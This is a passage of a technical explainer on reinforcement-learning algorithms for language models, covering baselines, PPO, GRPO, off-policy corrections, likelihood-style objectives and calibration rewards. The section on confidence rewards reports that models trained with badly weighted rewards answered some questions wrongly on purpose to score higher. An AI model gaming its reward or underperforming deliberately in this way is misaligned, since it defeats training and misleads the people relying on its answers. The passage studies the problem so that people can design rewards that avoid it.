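The sign for A differs between the last two columns. Training on the target text B lowers every other logit, including A's, in proportion to that output's probability. Reward training raises A's logit because A's reward is above the model's average. A's logit rises twice as much as B's, though both earn the same reward, because the model produces A twice as often.

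A step of size 1 along the reward gradient raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.36. The same step along the likelihood gradient raises it to 0.49, because the target text contains a correct answer that the model rarely gives on its own.

### Baselines and advantages

A practical weakness of the plain rule is that samples with zero reward, 70% of them in the example, produce no update. Rewards from a reward model cause a worse problem because they have no natural zero. If someone adds 10 to every reward, each sample of the wrong answer "112" strongly raises that answer's probability. Samples of correct answers have only a slightly stronger effect, so the updates favour correct answers only when averaged over a great many samples.

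Subtracting a *baseline* b from the reward fixes this. The difference, r − b, is the *advantage*. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the subtraction doesn't change the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The argument requires that b not depend on the sample whose score it is subtracted from, and that the samples come from the model being trained. This second condition becomes important in large systems.

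The baseline changes the variance, which is how widely the updates from single samples scatter around their average. In the example, with rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.3 cuts the variance, summed over the four logits, from 0.27 to 0.12. With rewards of 10 and 11, a baseline of 10.3 cuts it from about 65 to the same 0.12. The average update is identical in all four cases, so the baseline affects only how many samples it takes to estimate that average.

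Williams proved that the method works with any such baseline but had no theory for choosing one. The usual choice is an estimate of the expected reward for the prompt, and the main algorithms for language models differ largely in how they get it.

### PPO: a learned baseline and a limit on each update

REINFORCE uses each sample for one update and then throws it away. Reusing a batch for several updates would save work, but after the first update the samples no longer come from the current model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. Their method, PPO, compares each token's probability now with its probability when the model sampled it:

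$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises

$$\min\left( \rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \right)$$

where A_t is the token's advantage, clip confines the ratio to the stated range, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, training raises the probability until it reaches 0.60, where the gradient from that token becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, training stops lowering it at 0.40. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided: when updates for other tokens have moved this one in the wrong direction, its own gradient still works to bring it back.

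Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without its limit on policy changes, using seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, which is worse than acting at random.

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the *value model* or *critic*, which it trains to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so a PPO run may keep four large models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model.

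Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that language models don't need most of PPO's components. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less erratic than those of a robot controller that starts from random parameters. In their experiments on human preferences, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO on win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset. Those results are from fairly small models and short answers, and the case for dropping the critic is weaker for long chains of reasoning.

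### RLOO and GRPO: comparing samples with each other

A program can also estimate the expected reward by sampling several responses to the same prompt. In *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires.

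Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so the advantage is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so the advantage is 0 − 2/7, or −0.29.

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which DeepSeekMath introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

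$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward of sample i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the same group of eight, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.433. The two correct samples each get an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight for the standard deviation gives 1.62 and −0.54.) GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped formula, averages over the tokens of each answer, and subtracts a KL penalty, though many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

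DeepSeekMath drew 64 samples per question and made only one update per batch, so the ratio in PPO's formula is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools while they reason, writes out this special case. The method reduces to REINFORCE with a rescaled advantage and the KL penalty.

The rescaling is the disputed part. The table gives the advantages for different numbers of correct samples in a group of eight.

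| Correct samples | Reward minus mean: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 / −0.88 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, so a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this reduces the weight of a problem the model solves once in eight attempts, which may be the one it can learn most from. The book also shows that the Dr. GRPO advantage is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor, which here is 8/7.

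Averaging over tokens creates another bias. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 100 tokens carry the same total penalty, so each token of the longer answer gets a tenth as much. This may encourage a model to make its wrong answers longer. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed length instead of the answer's own length.

### One score for every token

RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one of the two correct samples reads "10 × 6 = 70 and 7 × 6 = 32, so the answer is 102". Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel. The sample still gets an advantage of 1.73, so training makes both false statements more probable. Similarly, if the only error in a wrong answer is in its last line, training makes the correct steps before it less probable. Determining which tokens contributed to the reward is the *credit assignment* problem. *A Brief Overview* (2026),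 a survey of training methods that use a model's own samples, calls it extremely difficult under GRPO.

The method still works because the errors partly average out. Suppose a false step occurs in one of the two correct samples and four of the six wrong ones. If the answers are equally long, the step's total weight is 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.58, so training discourages it. If it occurs in half of the correct samples and half of the wrong ones, the weights cancel. Reward training therefore removes false steps to the extent that they are associated with wrong answers, but it does not consistently discourage false reasoning that leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged.

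With a value model, PPO can assign credit to individual steps of an answer. If the predicted reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3 after a step, that step gets a negative advantage even when the final answer is right. But the grader usually scores only the complete answer, and DeepSeekMath notes that this makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes several methods that assign credit more finely without a value model. A program can restart a language model from any point in its answer, so VinePPO generates several continuations from a given point and counts how many succeed. If six of eight continuations succeed from before a step and two of eight from after it, the step lowered the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.25. This needs much more sampling. TEMPO avoids some of that sampling by finding places where existing samples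 share a beginning and then diverge. For agents, GiGPO compares actions that different samples took from the same state of the environment.

Another approach scores each step of the reasoning with a *process reward model*. DeepSeekMath tried this too, giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This adds another grader that can be wrong, and any errors in its step scores carry over into the credit each token receives.

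Ahmadian and colleagues take the opposite view, that training should treat the complete answer as a single action because only the complete answer has a real reward. Their results support this for replies to ordinary requests. Their view is less convincing for an agent that takes hundreds of actions, where a single score at the end gives very little information about any one of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* also cites VC-PPO and VAPO, PPO variants for long reasoning that benefit from a learned value model.

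### Samples that fall behind the model

The policy gradient assumes that every sample comes from the current model, but developers relax this assumption in large training runs to save time. A reasoning model may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for one answer, and if the system waits for a complete batch, most of its processors sit idle until the longest answer is finished. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers therefore commonly generate samples on one set of processors while another set updates the parameters. The model may change several times before a sample reaches the training step, so the sample is slightly off-policy.

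A less obvious source of mismatch is the use of different software to generate text quickly and to train the model. The two programs round numbers and order calculations differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

Training on old samples hurts performance. DeepSeekMath trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers in two ways, both with a coefficient of 1. One version used answers from the starting model, and the other used fresh answers from the current model. They performed about equally at first, but the version with fresh answers was clearly ahead later in training, when the current model had moved further from the starting one.

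The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the original model that generated it. If the current model is half as likely as the original model to produce a sample, the sample counts half as much. This corrects the average, but the ratio can become enormous. A ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and that one sample would dominate the batch.

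Practical methods accept some error in exchange for stability, and they do so in different ways:

- Truncated importance sampling corrects each token separately and caps its weight, often at 2.
- GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example above it would be 1.01. Averages over many tokens vary little, so the permitted range is very narrow, about 0.9997 to 1.0004.
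- CISPO, from the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model, limits the weight on each token but keeps its gradient.

CISPO addresses a weakness in PPO's clipping, which drops a token from the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013, the ratio is 1.3 and PPO stops reinforcing it, even though the model still rarely produces it. Rare tokens like this can start a useful step, such as checking an earlier result.

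Off-policy samples also invalidate the proof behind the baseline, which relied on the gradients of the log-probability averaging to zero. They no longer do if the samples come from another distribution. Suppose the generating system still gives "112" a probability of 0.60 while the current model gives it 0.54. With a constant positive weight on every sample, the average push on that logit is 0.06 times the weight instead of zero, which pulls the model back towards its older version. *Score centering*, a correction by Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts this average push at each token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many leading laboratories "quietly" use it, but names none of them.

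### Algorithms in use in 2026

GRPO and its variants are the default in published work. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), for example, describes a research agent trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* gives two reasons for this default: sampling many answers to one prompt is easy compared with repeating an experiment on a robot, and doing without a critic saves the memory that another full-sized model would need.

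Many developers also adopt changes from DAPO, an open training system from ByteDance. *APPO* (2026) lists four: a higher upper limit on the ratio, dynamic sampling, equal weight for every token in the loss, and a modified reward for answers that run too long. Dynamic sampling replaces prompts on which all samples get the same score, because every advantage in such a group is zero.

| Method | Source of the advantage | Treatment of off-policy samples |
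|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | reward minus any valid baseline | none |
| RLOO | reward minus the mean of the other samples | none |
| PPO | value model, separately for each token | ignores a token that has moved past 0.8 or 1.2 in the intended direction |
| GRPO | reward compared with the group, rescaled | same as PPO |
| DAPO | same as GRPO | same as PPO, with an upper limit of 1.28 |
| GSPO | same as GRPO | one averaged ratio for the whole answer |
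| CISPO | same as GRPO | limits the weight, keeps every token |

The newest variants address narrower problems. GDPO (2026) is for training with several rewards. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format. GDPO normalises each reward separately before combining them. DPPO (2026) replaces the limit on the ratio with a direct limit on how far the distribution over tokens moves, so rare tokens no longer hit the limit after a trivial change.

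It is hard to tell how much the choice of algorithm matters. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains one model to reproduce the abilities of a group of agents, compared PPO and GRPO with the same reward models. PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but the largest gap was 0.7 percentage points. Most papers on GRPO variants change one component and leave the rest at the default. Because the components interact, a gain reported for a new clipping rule may disappear with a different baseline or a different way of averaging over tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found few systematic comparisons.

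## How different are maximising likelihood and maximising expected reward?

When a grader marks each sample simply right or wrong, most of the algorithms in use raise some increasing function of the pass rate, and for one of them that function is close to the logarithm. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the shared objective as

$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, h\big(p_\theta(x)\big) \right]$$

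where p_θ(x) is the pass rate on prompt x and h is a function that rises with it. REINFORCE has h = p, which is the expected reward. Training on correct samples only has roughly h = log p, and GRPO has roughly h = arcsin √p.

The algorithms differ in how they weight each sample, and papers usually present this weighting as a way to reduce noise. Subtracting a baseline only reduces noise, but dividing by a quantity that depends on the pass rate also changes what training maximises.

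### Training on correct samples only

In *rejection sampling*, the model answers a prompt several times, a program discards the answers that the grader rejects, and training raises the likelihood of the rest. It looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the model as the author of the target texts. To find its objective, start from the gradient of the log of the pass rate, where C is the set of correct outputs:

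$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \in C\right]$$

The first step is the chain rule. The second uses the fact that p is the sum of the probabilities of the correct outputs, and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π from the derivation of REINFORCE. Since π/p is the probability of an output given that it is correct, the sum is an average over correct samples. So a supervised update on the model's own correct samples is, on average, a step up the gradient of log p.

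In the 17 × 6 example, the pass rate is 0.3, and two thirds of the correct samples are A. The table gives the push on each output's logit under three objectives.

| | Output | Expected reward | Log of the pass rate | Log-likelihood of target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "102" | +0.14 | +0.47 | −0.2 |
| B | "100 + 2 = 102" | +0.07 | +0.23 | +0.9 |
| C | "112" | −0.18 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| D | "I don't know" | −0.03 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

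The log column is the expected-reward column divided by 0.3. Its values for the wrong outputs are the same as in likelihood training on B. Its values for the two correct outputs also have the same total, 0.7, but are split differently. The wrong outputs lose probability even though the update never uses them, because raising the probability of the correct ones leaves less for the rest.

A step of size 1 along the log column raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.51, compared with 0.36 under expected reward and 0.49 under likelihood training. The log objective uses no target text and does as well as likelihood training, so most of likelihood training's advantage over expected reward came from the factor 1/0.3.

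The objective matches log p exactly if the program keeps sampling answers to each prompt until it has a set number of correct ones. If it draws a fixed number of answers and skips prompts with no correct ones, the objective only approaches log p as the number of answers drawn grows.

### The weight on each prompt

With a single prompt, dividing the gradient by the pass rate only lengthens the step. The division matters when different prompts would change the same parameters in different ways. If the objective sums h(p) over prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate, then by the chain rule each prompt contributes h′(p) ∇p to the gradient, so h′(p) is that prompt's weight.

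| Pass rate | REINFORCE: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1−p)) | Correct samples only: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1−p)) when rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves the prompt with probability p. This gives each prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Unlike GRPO, maximising log p gives almost no extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves.

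These weights matter when a model can't reach a high pass rate on every prompt. Suppose training on two prompts could end with pass rates of 0.5 on both, or 0.95 on one and 0.1 on the other. The uneven result has a higher average pass rate (0.525 against 0.5) and a higher value under GRPO's objective (1.67 against 1.57). Under the logarithm, the even result is clearly better (−0.69 against −1.18), because the logarithm heavily penalises a pass rate as low as 0.1.

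### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is the proper objective for right-or-wrong tasks and that expected reward is a crude approximation to it. They start from a standard series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here (1−p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, or 1 minus pass@k. The first term is −(1−p), which is the expected reward minus a constant, so ordinary reward training keeps this term and drops the rest. The difference is very small at a pass rate of 0.9, where the first term is −0.100 and the logarithm is −0.105, but large at a pass rate of 0.01, where they are −0.99 and −4.61. The dropped terms, which involve pass@2, pass@3 and so on, matter most on prompts that the model rarely solves.

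MaxRL changes one line of REINFORCE. It divides the sum of the correct samples' gradients by the number of correct samples, K, instead of the total number of samples, N. With a baseline, the advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, divided by that mean. In a group of eight with two correct answers, a correct answer gets 3 and a wrong one −1. RLOO gives 0.86 and −0.29, and GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. In all three methods, the correct answer's advantage is three times the size of the wrong one's, so for a given group their updates point in the same direction and differ only in size.

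Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by K gives, on average, exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. More samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log p, while in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. The approximation is still rough at ordinary sample sizes. With 16 samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets a weight of about 15 instead of 100, because all 16 samples fail 85% of the time and the prompt then contributes nothing.

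They tested the method in four settings:

- **Image classification.** An image has one correct label, so a program can also train on the exact likelihood. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial pass rate. MaxRL came close to exact likelihood training once it had enough samples per image.
- **Mazes.** A 3-million-parameter model trained on a million different mazes. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.
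- **School mathematics.** A 360-million-parameter model went through the same problems up to 50 times. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at the end.
- **Competition mathematics.** Models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 problems with 16 samples each. On four tests, MaxRL's pass rate matched or beat GRPO's. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answer from many samples, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO.

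The image experiment is the cleanest evidence that the weights matter, because REINFORCE and MaxRL had the same kind of rare successes to learn from. The mathematics results are more relevant to language models, but they come from small models trained for 1,000 steps. The training was also all on-policy, unlike many large training runs.

MaxRL needs right-or-wrong rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian et al., 2026) extends it to scores between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold as a pass mark and averaging over the thresholds.

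### Is the logarithm special?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain pass rate. On a single prompt, the same models maximise every increasing h. On many prompts, a sufficiently expressive model can put all its probability on correct answers to every prompt, which maximises every such h at once. They compare the choice to that between logistic regression and support vector machines, two classifiers that score errors differently but usually give similar results. They also dispute the name "maximum likelihood", because when several outputs are correct, log p isn't the likelihood of any observed text, so the usual statistical case for maximum likelihood doesn't apply.

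The argument about the shared maximum is correct, but it describes where training would end with unlimited capacity and time. Tajwar and colleagues measured where training ends in practice, and found that the weights made a large difference. The logarithm beat two alternatives in those settings, but this does not show that it is the best choice.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) connects the two objectives by weighting each prompt by p^−γ, where p is its pass rate. Setting γ to 0 gives REINFORCE, 1 gives the logarithm of the pass rate, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. The analysis is purely theoretical and finds no value of γ that is always best. The right value depends on whether the goal is a high pass rate or a high pass@k, on how easily each prompt's pass rate moves, and on noise. With γ = 1, a group with one correct answer moves the model as far on average as a group in which every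 answer is correct, even though the direction of the first group's step depends on a single sample.

Heavy weights on hard prompts also make a grader's mistakes more harmful. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. REINFORCE gives such a prompt little influence, while the logarithm gives it as much as any other.

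*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Tajwar also co-wrote, puts pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reward training into one loss, a weighted sum of log-probabilities. Each token has a weight of 1 in human-written target text, 1 divided by the estimated pass rate in a correct sample, and 0 in a wrong sample. REINFORCE fits the same correct samples but weights each prompt by its pass rate, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 counts fifty times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.01.

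Because all the kinds of data share one loss, a developer can mix them instead of using them in separate stages. In experiments on logic puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, the best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy than the best staged runs, although staged training was ahead at intermediate computing budgets.

The paper's direct comparison of the two objectives is less favourable to MaxRL than the earlier experiments. A 0.76-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, with other text making up 2% of the mixture. REINFORCE had the higher pass rate on mathematics, while MaxRL was more likely to get at least one of several samples correct. REINFORCE also did better on two science tests and had a lower loss on held-out text. This is roughly what we would expect from the weights, because the logarithm spreads effort over more problems and so makes the model somewhat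 less reliable on the ones it can already solve.

### Given answers and checked answers

Even with the logarithm as h, reward training can reinforce only outputs the model has sampled, whereas training on a target text can teach an output the model would practically never produce. Davis and Recht note that supervised learning could in principle use rejection sampling too, by drawing samples until one equals the target text. If the target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, that takes about a million samples. Likelihood training computes the same gradient directly from the text.

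Expected reward and every other h depend only on the total probability of the correct outputs A and B, but the updates still favour the more common one. A starts out twice as likely as B, and after the single step along the log gradient it is 2.5 times as likely. This effect is one reason reward-trained models lose diversity.

### Calibration under the two objectives

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Suppose that for some kind of yes-or-no question the model can't tell the cases apart, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. If it gives "yes" a probability of q, the two objectives are

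$$\text{log-likelihood: } 0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q) \qquad\quad \text{expected reward: } 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

If "yes" is the correct answer 70% of the time and the model answers "yes" with probability q, the log-likelihood is highest at q = 0.7. The expected reward keeps rising until q = 1, where it is 0.70, compared with 0.58 at q = 0.7. Always answering "yes" therefore maximises accuracy, but then nobody can see from the model's probabilities that it is wrong three times in ten. Statisticians call a score *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best average result, which is the case for log-loss but not for accuracy.

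The argument that all choices of h share a maximum does not apply to this example, because it assumes a model that can be right on every prompt, and here no model can. Expected reward and GRPO's objective are both highest at q = 1, but the log of the pass rate is highest at q = 0.7. This is because each question has a single correct answer, which makes log p the ordinary log-likelihood.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether likelihood training makes language models calibrated about whole answers, not just next tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, pretrained models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated.

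Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily be improved. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce the log-loss, and training tends to make such simple changes.

Models further trained on rewards or preferences were often overconfident. In one model family, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, even in pretrained models, which became underconfident on mathematics. A difference in calibration between a chat model and a reasoning model therefore can't be attributed entirely to the reward.

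*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) avoids part of that problem by following a single 8-billion-parameter model during training. As GRPO trained the model on mathematics, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became very confident in its wrong answers too.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Since the trouble comes from what the reward measures, a different reward can fix it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and rewarded both:

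$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a proper score from weather forecasting. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 if its confidence is 0.9 and −0.01 if its confidence is 0.1.

The reward needs the correctness term because the Brier term alone can favour deliberately wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the Brier term averages −p(1−p). An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right therefore averages −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Adding the correctness term changes the average to p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

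The log score doesn't work in the same role because its penalties have no limit, so a model can score higher by failing deliberately. When its best answer has a 50% chance of being correct, correctness plus the log score averages −0.19, while a deliberate failure again scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this incentive. The Brier term is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards answered some questions wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues had looked for this behaviour without finding clear evidence of it.

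Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
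| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by one point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The ordinary reward made calibration worse only on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, the untrained model was already so overconfident that getting more answers right narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

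For such rewards to work, the model must also sometimes state the right confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that on-policy training learns only from values that the model samples. If the model nearly always states 95%, training has few other values to learn from.

The choice of algorithm also affects calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the chance that disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using a proper log score as the reward. Calibration error was about 0.04 with PPO and RLOO, but 0.29 with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards lowered its error to 0.04, with almost no change in accuracy.

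This happens because all samples in a group share one observed outcome. Suppose the samples predict chances between 0.80 and 0.95. If the effect occurs, their log scores differ by only 0.17, and if it doesn't, by 1.39. Dividing by the spread of the scores magnifies the small reward for extra confidence and shrinks the large penalty, so the model's predictions drift towards 0 or 1.

A model that chooses from a fixed list of options doesn't need to state a confidence, because a program can read the probability of each option directly. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained a small model of this kind with a reward of correctness minus the probability it gave to the sampled option. In the 70% example, if the model gives "yes" probability q, "yes" earns 0.7 − q on average and "no" earns q − 0.7. Training therefore makes "yes" more probable when q is below 0.7 and less probable when q is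 above it. At exactly 0.7, both rewards average zero, so the average update is zero. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a short proof that the expected update is half a gradient descent step on the Brier score.

After a brief supervised start, Gan and colleagues' model reached 71.7% accuracy with this reward and 72.0% with a supervised loss. Calibration error was lower with the reward (0.076 against 0.093), but the model also gave confident answers to more of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence (21.6% against 17.5%). *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reported a less favourable result on a similar task. Learning from sampled answers brought no improvement, while computing the gradient exactly over all the options reduced calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points.

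When the correct option is known, the exact method is also simpler, and there is little reason to sample. Sampling becomes necessary when the system learns only the result of the action it chose. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a system that sends a message to one department and learns whether that department was the right one, but, if it wasn't, does not learn which one was.

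## How much can a model learn from a single score?

A system that learns only whether it chose the right department gets less information than one that learns which department was right. Information theory measures the difference in *bits*. An outcome that had probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. If a model passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

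$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, the *entropy* of the result. The entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero when the result is almost certain beforehand.

In his blog post *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the information in a single score with that in a target text of one token. Revealing the right token supplies −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it supplies more information when p is low. The last column below gives the chance that a group of 16 samples contains both a pass and a fail.

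| Pass rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail result | Bits from the correct token | Chance of mixed results in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 | 15% |

On average, the correct token carries at least as much information as the pass-or-fail result, because anyone who knows the token can work out whether a given guess was right. The bottom two rows seem to show the opposite because the entropy averages over both outcomes, while the figure for the token covers only the case in which the model's most probable answer is correct.

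Patel adds that, according to the scaling laws for pretraining, each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens needs four such increases to reach a pass rate of 0.1, and throughout that range a pass-or-fail result carries less than half a bit of information.

Longer outputs widen the gap, because a target text gives a signal at every token and a grader usually gives one result per sample. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token carries about 3 bits late in pretraining. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer gets less than 0.0001 bits per token from the grader, and an agent that writes a million gets a hundredth of that. Ord acknowledges that these estimates are upper limits on what a model could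 learn, and that training may fall well short of them.

### Prompts that give no signal

GRPO and RLOO use only the differences in score within a group of samples, so the model learns nothing from a group whose samples all pass or all fail. At a pass rate of 0.01, this happens in 85% of groups of 16, and those groups take as much compute to generate as the rest.

Developers can simply drop easy prompts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed every prompt whose pass rate had reached 0.9, and this improved the model. Developers have more to lose by dropping hard prompts, which contain what the model has yet to learn.

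When a model never solves a problem, one option is to go back to training on target texts. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects written solutions to such problems and fine-tunes the model on them. Once the model solves a problem occasionally, training switches to the reward signal and uses more samples per prompt.

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) showed a model written solutions without training it to reproduce them. At the start of training they put two worked examples in front of half the prompts, then steadily reduced that share to zero. The reward applied only to what the model wrote. They tried this on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases, with a 7-billion-parameter model that at first solved none of the test problems.

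| Training | Valid Q code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with worked examples | 80.9% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write code that runs. The examples helped it produce some programs that also worked correctly, which the reward could then reinforce. But on five kinds of puzzle, the approach improved RLOO's results on three and made them worse on two.

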